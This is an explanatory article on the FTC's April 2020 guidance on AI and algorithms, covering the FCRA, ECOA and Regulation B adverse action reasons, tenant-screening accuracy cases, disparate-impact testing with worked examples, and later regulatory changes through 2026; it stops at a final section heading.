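# The FTC's April 2020 guidance "Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms"

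## What the guidance is and which laws it rests on

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces consumer protection law against most businesses other than banks. On April 8, 2020, Andrew Smith, the director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, published *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* on the agency's business blog. The post is about companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) and algorithms to make decisions about consumers, such as whom to lend to, whom to rent to and on what terms. Smith (2020) grouped the advice under five headings. Companies should be transparent, explain their decisions to consumers, ensure their decisions are fair, ensure their data and models are "robust and empirically sound," and hold themselves accountable for compliance, ethics, fairness and nondiscrimination. Each heading covers three pieces of advice, and most of the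 fifteen rest on a statute or a case the FTC had already brought.

Smith's central claim was that automated decision-making is not new, even though the technology has become more sophisticated. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974, and lenders had been applying both to machine-based credit models for decades. On this view, a company with a new machine learning model already had legal duties and needed to find out which ones applied.

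### A blog post, not a rule

The guidance was a blog post by the head of one FTC bureau. The news service MLex, in *FTC issues guidance on use of artificial intelligence, algorithms* (2020), labeled it an "FTC Business Alert," and law firms called it a statement, a guide or guidance. It created no legal duty, so the FTC would still have had to prove that a company that ignored it had violated a statute.

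The agency has stronger legal tools than guidance, which the FTC (2025) describes. To make a trade regulation rule, the Commission must have reason to believe that a practice is prevalent, define it "with specificity," and offer informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. A company that then breaks the rule owes a civil penalty for each violation if it knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule. A policy statement is weaker than a rule and sets out how the Commission as a body interprets the law. The FTC still takes its definition of deception from one. A consent order applies to a single company, which settles the FTC's charges without admitting liability and faces a civil penalty for each later breach of the order.

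The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, had asked the FTC for a rule on February 3, 2020, two months before Smith's post. EPIC's *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce* described companies making "life-altering decisions" with tools that outsiders could not inspect. Its leading example was HireVue, a firm that scored job candidates from video interviews and games without showing them the factors or logic behind the score. The petition also quoted FTC commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who had said that January that it was "imperative" for the agency to use all its authority at once. EPIC called the petition the first formal attempt to establish federal regulations for commercial AI. An FTC spokeswoman confirmed receiving it but declined to comment further, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Should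 Regulate Artificial Intelligence, EPIC Petition Says* (2020).

The White House, by contrast, was urging restraint in regulating AI. Covington's *AI Update* (2020) reported that it had released ten draft principles for AI regulation on January 7, with a 60-day comment period. In the draft memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020), then acting director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to avoid steps that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and to consider new regulation only after deciding it was necessary. The alternatives he listed included policy statements and guidance issued under existing statutory authority. EPIC cited the same draft in support of its petition because the ten principles include fairness, disclosure and transparency.

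Smith mentioned neither document, so we can only guess whether either influenced him. His post fits Vought's preference for guidance under existing law much better than it fits EPIC's request for a rule. Such requests continued after the post. In November 2025, *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Deceptive Pricing Architecture and Algorithmic Market Manipulation* (Gonzalez, 2025) asked the FTC for a rule on disclosing AI systems that companies use for profiling and pricing.

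### The earlier FTC work behind it

One of the two pieces of FTC work that Smith named as background was a January 2016 report, *Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?* The 33-page report grew out of a 2014 workshop, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Releases Report on Benefits and Risks of Big Data*. The FTC's report surveyed the FCRA, the FTC Act and the equal opportunity laws. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *FTC Report Examines Legal and Policy Considerations for Big Data Analytics* that the FTC was proposing no new law but believed existing statutes already applied to some uses of big data. Smith told every operator of an algorithm to ask four questions from the report: how representative the data set is, whether the model accounts for biases, how accurate the predictions are, and whether relying on the data raises ethical or fairness concerns.

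Smith had analyzed the report for a trade journal in 2016, when he was a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling. Nonaka and Smith (2016), in *The FTC report on how big data interacts with the law*, read it as implying that existing legal frameworks were enough to deal with the risks. They also observed that those frameworks are open-ended and leave regulators "significant discretion." Smith was a regulator by 2020, and his guidance depends on both points.

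The second piece of work was a hearing on algorithms and AI at Howard University School of Law on November 13 and 14, 2018. The FTC invited public comment on how well its current tools, including the FTC Act, the FCRA and ECOA, dealt with these technologies, and on whether enforcing existing law was sufficient or new laws were necessary. Smith wrote that experience and existing laws "can offer important lessons" for companies, which does not quite answer whether those laws are sufficient.

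### The three statutes

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the broadest of the three, bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice, whether or not the company intended to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Nearly all of Smith's Section 5 examples are deception cases. The dating site Ashley Madison allegedly used fake profiles to draw in customers, and Facebook allegedly told users that they could opt in to facial recognition when the setting was on by default.

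The FCRA governs consumer information that companies assemble and pass on for decisions about credit, employment, insurance, housing and similar benefits. It covers companies in three roles. A consumer reporting agency assembles the information and supplies it to others, and it must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy." A furnisher supplies data about its own customers to such an agency. A user buys the resulting report or score to make a decision. Credit bureaus are consumer reporting agencies, and so is any software firm that does the same job, whatever it calls its product. Smith warns companies not to assume they are exempt because they do AI rather than consumer reports.

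ECOA applies only to credit. The U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition* bars creditors from discriminating against an applicant, in any part of a credit transaction, over age, sex, marital status, race, color, national origin or religion. It also bars them from discriminating because the applicant's income comes from public assistance, or because the applicant has in good faith used rights under the consumer credit laws. ECOA and its implementing rule, Regulation B, also require creditors to give reasons when they refuse an application. The FTC enforces ECOA against most non-bank providers of financial services, while other agencies supervise the banks.

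The penalties for a first violation differ by statute. Under Section 5 alone, the FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for one. It can seek an order or an injunction, and then penalties if the company breaks the order. The exception is a practice the Commission has already condemned in a fully litigated case, where it can seek penalties from other companies that continue the practice despite knowing of that decision. Under the FCRA, the FTC can sue for penalties without first obtaining an order if knowing violations form a pattern or practice. The U.S. Code's *Administrative enforcement* section for the FCRA caps these penalties at $2,500 per violation, adjusted by the agency for inflation, so the total can be large for a system that scores thousands of people. Consumers can sue as well, and under the U.S. Code a willful violation can cost a company $100 to $1,000 per person even without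 proof of actual loss, plus punitive damages and attorney's fees.

Furnishers are partly exempt from penalties. A court cannot penalize a company for breaching the basic duty to furnish accurate data unless the company has already violated an injunction or order against such breaches. This may explain why Smith, when he warned furnishers of "big fines" in the 2020 guidance, cited the lack of written accuracy policies, which breaches a separate duty.

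The route to a penalty is less direct under ECOA. In 1976, Congress let the FTC enforce the federal credit regulation, Regulation B, as though it were one of the agency's own trade regulation rules, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Administrative enforcement* section for ECOA. The FTC kept this power when Congress rewrote the section in 2010. A lender can therefore owe a civil penalty for its first violation of Regulation B if it knew or should have known that it was breaking the rule.

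### Sorting a system by law

A company's first practical step is to work out which of the three statutes apply to each system it runs. ECOA applies if the system helps decide whether someone gets credit, or on what terms. The FCRA applies if the system uses consumer data bought from others, or supplies such data to others, for decisions about eligibility for credit, jobs, insurance, housing or the like. Section 5 applies in both cases, and it is usually the only one of the three that applies to other systems.

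One model can easily bring a lender under all three statutes. For example, a non-bank lender that makes credit decisions with a model built from its own repayment records is subject to ECOA and Regulation B. It might fall outside the FCRA if it used only those records and the application form, but few lenders do. Once it pulls a credit bureau file, it becomes a user under the FCRA, and if it reports its borrowers' payments to the bureau, it also becomes a furnisher.

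Smith gives the example of a background check company that uses AI to predict whether an applicant will be a good tenant, drawing on criminal records, credit history and perhaps social media or shopping data, and sells the score to a landlord. The vendor is probably a consumer reporting agency. The landlord is a user, and if the score leads to a refusal or a higher rent, the landlord owes the applicant an adverse action notice, which is due to anyone turned down or offered worse terms because of such data. ECOA ordinarily does not apply, because the landlord is not extending credit. Vendors already risked penalties by 2020. RealPage, whose software matched housing applicants to criminal records, had paid a $3 million penalty for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy.

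Vendors have tried to avoid the FCRA by posting a website disclaimer that customers may not use their profiles for eligibility decisions. Nonaka and Smith explained that a disclaimer is not enough, citing FTC actions against the online data brokers Spokeo and Instant Checkmate. The broker also has to vet its customers, bind them by contract and monitor what they do.

The same article discusses a case that is hard to classify. In a footnote to its 2016 report, the FTC said the FCRA can cover a report even after the seller has removed a person's identity, and even if the report describes a group of consumers. Nonaka and Smith accepted this for data that could still be linked to an individual. They objected to extending it to group averages, because a person can hardly dispute or correct information about everyone else in the group. Smith did not return to the question in his 2020 post, though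 it matters to any vendor that scores people by neighborhood or customer segment.

A shop's chatbot that answers questions about sizes and returns is an easy case. It doesn't decide anyone's eligibility for anything, so only Section 5 applies. The shop's main duty is not to mislead customers, including about whether they are talking to a person. But which laws apply depends on how the chatbot is used. If the shop lets it approve customers for a store credit card, the shop is making credit decisions and has to work out again which laws apply.

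### Where Smith wrote "must" and where he wrote "consider"

The wording of the 2020 guidance follows this sorting, although the headings don't show it. Smith used "must" and "required" where the FCRA or ECOA imposes a duty. Users of consumer reports must send adverse action notices. Creditors must give specific reasons for a refusal, so they must know what data their model uses and how. Furnishers must keep written policies and investigate disputes.

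Outside those areas, Smith only suggests steps for companies to consider. A company using AI to make decisions about consumers "in any context" should consider how it would explain a decision if asked. A company that makes important decisions with data it collected directly from the consumer should consider providing a copy and letting the consumer dispute it. Smith is even more tentative about testing for discriminatory outcomes, writing that companies "should consider whether they should engage in self-testing," though a few lines earlier he told them that rigorous testing would save them "a lot of problems."

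The bold instructions between the headings and the text are the hardest to match to a law, because they are phrased as commands whatever the law behind them. The text supporting "Make sure that your AI models are validated and revalidated" concerns lending laws, and Smith wrote only that those laws "encourage" statistically sound models, but the instruction reads like a universal duty.

Some law firm summaries blurred the line between the FTC's recommendations and legal requirements. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020), a law firm post co-written by former FTC commissioner Terrell McSweeny, correctly reported that the FTC "recommends" validation. But Crowell & Moring's *Recent FTC Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (2020) told clients that models "must be validated," and Cooley's *AI and Algorithms* (2020) presented the lending standard as an FCRA requirement.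 Cooley also wrote that a health-care algorithm that had disadvantaged Black patients violated ECOA. That algorithm had nothing to do with credit, and Smith had cited it to warn that well-intentioned algorithms can still cause harm, without alleging a violation.

### How lawyers read it in spring 2020

Most law firms told their clients that little in the post was new. Proskauer's *A New Frontier or Back to Basics* (2020) called it a reminder of the "golden rules" of consumer protection, and Holland & Knight (2020) read it as reaffirming that the law on human decisions and older automated decisions applies equally to sophisticated AI.

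Other commentators read the guidance as a warning. Cooley put "heightened scrutiny" in its headline. Burstein and Hutnik, in *FTC Guidance on AI*, wrote that by using AI carefully, companies could avoid the FTC's attention and prepare for future rules, such as those in a pending California privacy initiative. In late May, Crowell & Moring called the guidance significant for its breadth and advised companies to watch how the agency applied it "in the years ahead."

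The two readings are compatible. If the law is old, the FTC needs no new rule before it sues, and a company that has read the post will find it harder to claim surprise. Smith encouraged the sterner reading. Cooley quoted him as saying at a panel soon after publication that the FTC would like companies to validate their algorithms themselves, "not waiting for a third party to sort of blow the whistle." He said regulators had expected this of lenders for years. The post had said that companies "may want to consider" outside testing.

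## Telling people about an automated decision and giving reasons

A company's first duties apply before it makes any decision about a person. They come from Section 5's ban on deception, and Smith illustrated them with four cases the FTC had already settled.

### Before the decision

Two of the cases involve fake people. The Ashley Madison case was over invented dating profiles, and Devumi allegedly sold fake followers, subscribers and likes to people and companies that wanted to look popular online. Smith concluded that a company could face an FTC action if its chatbot, deepfake or fake profile misleads consumers, but he did not tell companies to label every chatbot. Under the FTC's definition, a chatbot that passes for a person is deceptive only if the customer's false belief matters to their choices. It clearly does on a dating site, but probably doesn't when someone asks a shop for its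 opening hours.

Ashley Madison's operators settled with the FTC, 13 states and the District of Columbia in December 2016. They paid $1.66 million and accepted a 20-year order, according to King & Spalding's *AshleyMadison.com Operators Settle With FTC And States For $1.66 Million*. The FTC had also charged them with failing to protect the data of 36 million users, which hackers exposed in 2015, so it is unclear how much they would have paid over fake profiles alone. Devumi's owner settled in 2019 for a $2.5 million judgment, of which he had to pay $250,000.

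Smith's warning about secretly collecting sensitive data is based on the Facebook case. Facebook had described its facial recognition setting as opt-in, but it was already on for tens of millions of users. The company paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019, mostly because the FTC accused it of violating an earlier consent order on privacy. Facial recognition was one of several charges, and that charge was that Facebook had misdescribed a setting, which is narrower than secret collection. The FTC used the same theory in 2021 against the photo app Everalbum.

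CompuCredit, which marketed credit cards to people with poor credit, is the only one of the four that used an algorithm to make decisions about its customers. Its behavioral scoring model could cut a cardholder's credit limit after cash advances or payments at places such as bars, nightclubs and massage parlors. The FTC sued in 2008, alleging that the company didn't tell customers this when they signed up or when it cut their limits. CompuCredit settled that December by agreeing to reverse an estimated $114 million in fees, though the refunds mostly addressed other charges about hidden upfront costs. Smith concluded from the case that companies should tell customers if an algorithm may alter their terms.

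### Who owes a notice, and what goes in it

When a company makes a decision about someone, it may owe them a notice under the FCRA, ECOA or both. The FCRA notice depends on the source of the data, so any user of a consumer report can owe one, including landlords, employers and insurers, even if the report was only part of the reason for the decision. The ECOA notice applies only to creditors' decisions, but creditors owe it even if they used nothing except the application form and their own records.

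The FCRA notice mainly tells the person where to find the data used in the decision. According to the Federal Reserve, the user of the report must give the name, address and telephone number of the consumer reporting agency. The user must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and that the person has a right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. If the user relied on a credit score, the user must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

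Smith's tenant example shows which duties fall on the landlord and which on the screening company. Suppose a screening company gives an applicant 58 out of 100 and the landlord, who wants at least 65, refuses or asks for a higher rent. The landlord, not the screening company, must give the applicant the notice. The screening company must follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, show the applicant the information in their file and investigate any dispute.

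Neither the landlord nor the agency has to tell the applicant why the score was 58. ECOA's duty to give reasons doesn't apply to a landlord, and the FCRA allows an agency to leave risk scores and predictors out of the file it discloses. The FCRA defines a credit score as a tool lenders use to predict credit behavior, so a tenant score may not qualify, in which case the landlord doesn't have to list key factors either. The applicant can discover that the file contains someone else's conviction and have it removed, but may never learn how much it affected the score. Smith's instruction to "explain why" to anyone denied something of value goes well beyond what the law requires here.

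### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have to do more under Regulation B, a rule written by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must normally be in writing and include the lender's name and address, a statement of ECOA's ban on discrimination, and the name of the federal agency that oversees the lender. It must also give the specific reasons, or tell applicants that they can get them within 30 days of asking if they ask within 60 days of the notice.

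The duty to give notice can arise before a consumer fills in a formal application. If a lender evaluates a consumer's information in response to an informal inquiry and says it would not approve a loan, it has refused an application and owes the notice. This can happen when a lender's chatbot answers "would I qualify?" Cutting an existing customer's credit limit also generally counts as adverse action, so a lender that cut limits as CompuCredit did would owe reasons as well as advance disclosure.

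The reasons must be the principal ones, and they must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Suppose a lender's scorecard awards points for each item in an application. To find out what lowered a particular applicant's score, the lender compares the applicant's points on each item with the average for people who barely passed. The applicant is 85 points behind in total, with 40 due to a late payment, 25 to few credit references, 15 to high card balances and 5 to a short credit history.

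The notice should then give three reasons: delinquent credit obligations, an insufficient number of credit references and high card balances. Together they account for 80 of the 85 points. Regulation B does not fix the number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender must include every principal reason, but a 5-point factor hardly qualifies as one, so the lender can reasonably stop at three.

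"Your score was too low" is not a lawful reason to give an applicant, even when it is true. It doesn't tell them what to check or change. An applicant who is told "delinquent credit obligations" can check whether the late payment happened, and one who is told "high card balances" can pay them down.

If the lender bought a credit score from a bureau and used it in the refusal, the FCRA also requires the lender to give the applicant a second list, showing the key factors that lowered that score in order of importance. If the 85 points had come off a bureau's score, all four items would go on this list, with the late payment first and the short history last. Smith wrote that lenders must disclose "at least four key factors," but four is the maximum, or five if one of them is the number of times companies have recently checked the person's file. The second list can't replace the first, because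 the lender may have refused for a reason the bureau didn't score, such as income.

Smith also overstated lenders' obligations when he wrote that they must be able to explain to the consumer how their model uses data to reach a decision. The CFPB's commentary does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. It must disclose even an odd factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, but does not have to justify the factor's connection to repayment.

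### When the model is too complex to rank its reasons

Even on a simple scorecard, the reasons can be ranked in more than one acceptable order. The CFPB allows a shortfall to be measured against the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or against the average for all applicants. If all applicants have fewer credit references on average than those who just pass, the applicant in the example might be only 10 points behind the overall average on references but still 15 behind on card balances. The second and third reasons would then change places.

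Machine learning models make the problem worse because their inputs overlap. Imagine a model that takes off 20 points for a late payment and 30 points if a person has either high total balances or several cards at their limit. The two card inputs usually occur together and carry much the same information, so the model takes off no more than 30 when it sees both. An applicant with all three problems loses 50 points. How many of them each input cost depends on the method of counting:

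| Method | Late payment | High balances | Cards at limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one problem at a time and see how far the score rises | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Start from a clean record and add the problems, high balances first | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Average over every order of adding them | 20 | 15 | 15 |

The three methods produce different reasons for the same refusal by the same model. With the first, the notice would not mention card debt, because if either card problem were fixed alone, the other would still hurt the application just as much. With the second, card debt is the main reason. The third, which underlies a popular technique called Shapley values, ranks the late payment first.

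Retraining a model can also change the reasons applicants receive. When two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, a model can predict about as well using either one, so a small change in the training data can shift weight from one to the other. Two applicants with identical records who apply a month apart could therefore receive different reasons if the model was retrained in between.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is not a defense, and that the law does not permit lenders to use a model so complex that they cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions. An endnote covers explanation software, which many lenders run on a model after it has made its decision. The CFPB warned that such explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible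 for more opaque models.

That answer seems right for a lender that cannot tell what drove a refusal, but it does not determine which of several defensible rankings to use. The commentary gives lenders some choice by allowing any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two approved comparisons. In the example, the obvious fix is to treat the two card inputs as a single factor, "high card balances." All three methods then assign 30 points to that factor and 20 to the late payment.

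Grouping has limits, however. The CFPB wrote in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that a lender whose model refuses an applicant because of their profession would probably break the law by giving the reason as "insufficient projected income," even though profession and income are closely related. It took the same view of a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop and gives the reason as "purchasing history." The lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods. The agency also told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form when the real one was missing.

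### What is left of the two circulars

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. NCLC (2025), a consumer law center, counted 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said it would now issue guidance only when that guidance was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. It was also cutting back enforcement, partly because other agencies, including the FTC, had overlapping powers. The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final," but both circulars are still on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

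The duty to give reasons did not depend on the circulars. They were policy statements that bound nobody outside the agency, and they mostly quoted ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary, all of which remain in force. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. But the changes concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires lenders to disclose the factors actually scored, even if they may seem strange to the applicant.

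Lenders and applicants have lost the CFPB's explicit statement that a model's opacity is no defense, along with its examples about professions and shopping. A lender could now try to argue that opacity is a defense, but the rule contains no exception for complex models. The change in enforcement matters more in practice. The CFPB has said it will not prioritize cases against companies for departing from withdrawn guidance, which leaves more of the enforcement to the FTC, the bank regulators, the states and private lawsuits. NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

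### After the decision: access, disputes and accuracy

A person who receives an FCRA notice can get the report for free and dispute anything in it. The consumer reporting agency must then investigate, generally within 30 days, and correct or delete information that is wrong or that it cannot verify. The agency also passes the dispute to the furnisher, which must investigate too. Furnishers must also investigate disputes that consumers send them directly, and they may not supply data they have reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate.

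These rights depend on how the company obtained the data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses a borrower after reviewing their rental history. If the history came in a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied it. If the borrower handed over the records, the borrower has no report to request and no agency to dispute it with. Smith only suggested access and correction for such cases, but Colorado will soon require something similar. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in the state will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data an AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct it.

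Disputes come too late for many renters, because the landlord has usually rented the apartment to someone else by the time the screening company corrects the file. The duty to get reports right the first time therefore matters more in tenant screening, and the FTC has repeatedly enforced it there. In 2018, RealPage agreed to pay $3 million to settle FTC allegations that its matching criteria were too loose. Its software allegedly required an exact match on the last name but only a rough match on a first name, middle name or date of birth, so a renter's report could include the record of a stranger with a similar name.

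The FTC's next large case, eight months after Smith's post, was against AppFolio, which sells software to property managers. AppFolio paid $4.25 million in December 2020. The FTC alleged that it had passed on criminal and eviction records from an outside vendor without reasonable checks, so that some reports contained another person's records or listed the same record more than once. The FTC also alleged that AppFolio had reported eviction and arrest records more than seven years old, which the FCRA generally forbids.

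In October 2023, TransUnion and its rental screening unit agreed to pay $15 million, with $11 million for consumers and $4 million as a penalty, to settle charges by the FTC and the CFPB. The agencies said the unit's reports included sealed eviction records, counted some eviction cases several times and misstated how some cases had ended. They also said the unit failed to tell renters which vendors supplied the records, which made errors harder to correct at the source.

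In all three cases the FTC alleged faults in the records and the matching, and it did not have to show that anyone's score was a poor predictor. The CFPB tried to spell out the matching duty in a 2021 opinion on agencies that match records by name alone. It withdrew that opinion along with the circulars, but the FTC based its cases on the FCRA's requirement of "maximum possible accuracy," which is unchanged.

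## Testing a model for discrimination and accuracy

The tenant-screening cases involved inaccurate records, but a model can use accurate records and still turn down far more people from one group than from another. Smith's advice on this problem is the most technical part of the 2020 guidance, and federal policy has since moved further from that advice than from anything else he wrote.

### The test Smith described

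Smith wrote that the FTC could use ECOA to challenge a company that bases credit decisions on ZIP codes if this has a "disparate impact" on particular ethnic groups. A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others, whatever the company intended.

The guidance says the FTC first checks a model's inputs for ethnic factors and for proxies, which are variables that stand in for them. It gives census tract as an example of a proxy, since many American neighborhoods are segregated enough for an address to reveal a good deal about race. A model without such inputs can still fail, because the agency also looks at outcomes, such as the price each group pays for credit. If one group does worse, the agency reviews the company's justification for the model and considers whether a less discriminatory alternative "would achieve the same results."

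Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants their race, so companies running this test themselves estimate it from surnames and addresses. The estimates are often wrong about individuals, but they can be good enough for comparing averages.

The results of a lender's self-test may also become evidence against the lender. Regulation B keeps a self-test confidential only if it creates information the lender couldn't get from its own loan files, such as when the lender sends out people who pose as borrowers. A statistical study of a model's approvals doesn't qualify. That may be why Smith wrote so hesitantly about self-testing.

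### A worked example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and two models to choose from. Model A uses the applicant's location and model B does not.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group 1 | 600 | 580 |
| Approved in group 2 | 420 | 510 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Total loans | 1,020 | 1,090 |
| Default rate | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Defaults | 51 | about 56 |

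Many testers compare the ratio with a benchmark of four-fifths, or 0.80, which model A fails and model B passes. The benchmark comes from employment law. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) say that federal agencies will generally treat a group's hiring rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Regulation B has never set such a benchmark for credit.

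Even in hiring, a ratio above 0.80 doesn't rule out adverse impact, because a smaller gap can count if it is statistically significant. Model B's gap of seven percentage points is significant, because with this many applicants chance alone would produce a gap that large less than twice in a thousand tries.

Whether model B achieves "the same results" depends on what the lender is trying to achieve. Its default rate is 0.1 percentage points higher, so it fails if the phrase is read literally. But default rates on about a thousand loans can easily vary by half a percentage point by chance, and a literal test would rule out almost any alternative.

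Profit is a more sensible measure. Model B produces 70 more loans and between four and five more defaults. If the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $8,000 on each default, it makes about $29,000 more with model B. If it earns only $400 on each repaid loan, it makes about $10,500 less with model B. The two models are equally profitable when a default costs about 14 times what a repaid loan earns.

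The official commentary on Regulation B was less strict than Smith's phrase. Under the commentary at the time, a practice with a disparate impact could be lawful if it met a legitimate business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. The lender with the $1,000 margin would have had trouble defending model A under that wording, while the lender with the $400 margin would have had a real argument.

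Both would also have to be cautious about the 5.1% if they had been using model A. Model B approves at least 90 people in group 2 whom model A would refuse, so a lender that had used model A would have no repayment records for them. It would have to estimate how they would repay from similar borrowers or make some trial loans.

Smith didn't say how large a gap matters, how much accuracy a lender must give up to narrow it, or how many alternative models a lender has to try before it can stop looking. The last omission is serious now that software can generate thousands of alternatives.

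### The health-care algorithm

Smith opened and closed his post with an algorithm that didn't use race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) studied about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used commercial software to find patients who needed extra care, and the software automatically identified those with scores in the top 3% for the program. The study compared the scores with patients' actual health and found that, at the cutoff, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

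The cause was that the software predicted future medical costs, which its developers had used as a stand-in for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The cost predictions were accurate, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so a check of predictive accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

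Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cutoff. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. That figure measures the size of the bias, and a usable replacement model would not necessarily reach it. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% with one that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model is a less discriminatory alternative and arguably also a better product for a hospital looking for sick patients.

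Smith cited the study as a reason to consider outside testing, since "outside, objective observers" had found the problem. But the hospital's records gave those observers the scores, the data behind them and what later happened to the patients, which an outsider testing a lender's model would rarely get. The software's manufacturer then confirmed the result on its own data from 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer could have run the same test earlier, so the study is also a good argument for testing in-house.

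### What counts as a sound model

For accuracy, Smith borrowed Regulation B's standard for when a credit scoring system qualifies as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." The developer must compare creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and build and validate the system with accepted statistical methods. The lender must revalidate the system periodically and adjust it when its predictions get worse.

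The encouragement Smith saw in the lending laws is a rule that lets a lender score an applicant's age directly only if its system meets the standard. Even then, the lender may not count age against anyone who is 62 or older. A lender that ignores age can lawfully use a system that doesn't meet the standard.

Regulation B sets no timetable for revalidation. The commentary suggests checking the delinquency rate in each score band, or checking whether current applicants still resemble the ones used to build the model. If the default rate in a band rises from 5% to 8%, the lender has to find out why and adjust the system. A lender can start with a model built on other companies' data, but it must validate the model against its own borrowers once it has enough of them.

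None of this measures differences between groups. Model A could fully meet the standard, and so could a credit model with the same kind of fault as the hospital software. The four questions Smith took from the FTC's 2016 report also cover bias and ethics, but a hospital that asked them about the cost model would have found the fault only if someone had thought to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

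### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." He told agencies to give its enforcement low priority and gave several officials, including the FTC chair, 45 days to review pending cases that relied on it. An executive order can't amend ECOA, but this one made a case like Smith's ZIP code example very unlikely.

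The CFPB then removed disparate impact from Regulation B in amendments that took effect in July 2026. It adopted the change as proposed in November 2025, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

The legal dispute is over whether ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics covers the effects of an action. The CFPB concluded that it does not, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). Opponents argue that it does, and that the Supreme Court used the same language in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original Regulation B, had relied on ECOA's legislative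 history rather than its text.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file briefs until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The site expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed the second suit in federal district court in Boston on October 29.

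Two of the plaintiffs in the Washington case, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for bias and expect to lose business. Regulation B never explicitly required lenders to test their algorithms for accidental bias, although National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* says banks will no longer be legally required to do so. Lenders tested because they could be liable for the results, and the CFPB has now removed that liability from its rule.

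Lenders still have reasons to test. ECOA continues to prohibit intentional discrimination, so a lender may not choose ZIP codes to exclude an ethnic group. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act does allow disparate-impact claims.

State law is another reason to test a model. Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest, a student lender whose model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact.

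### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

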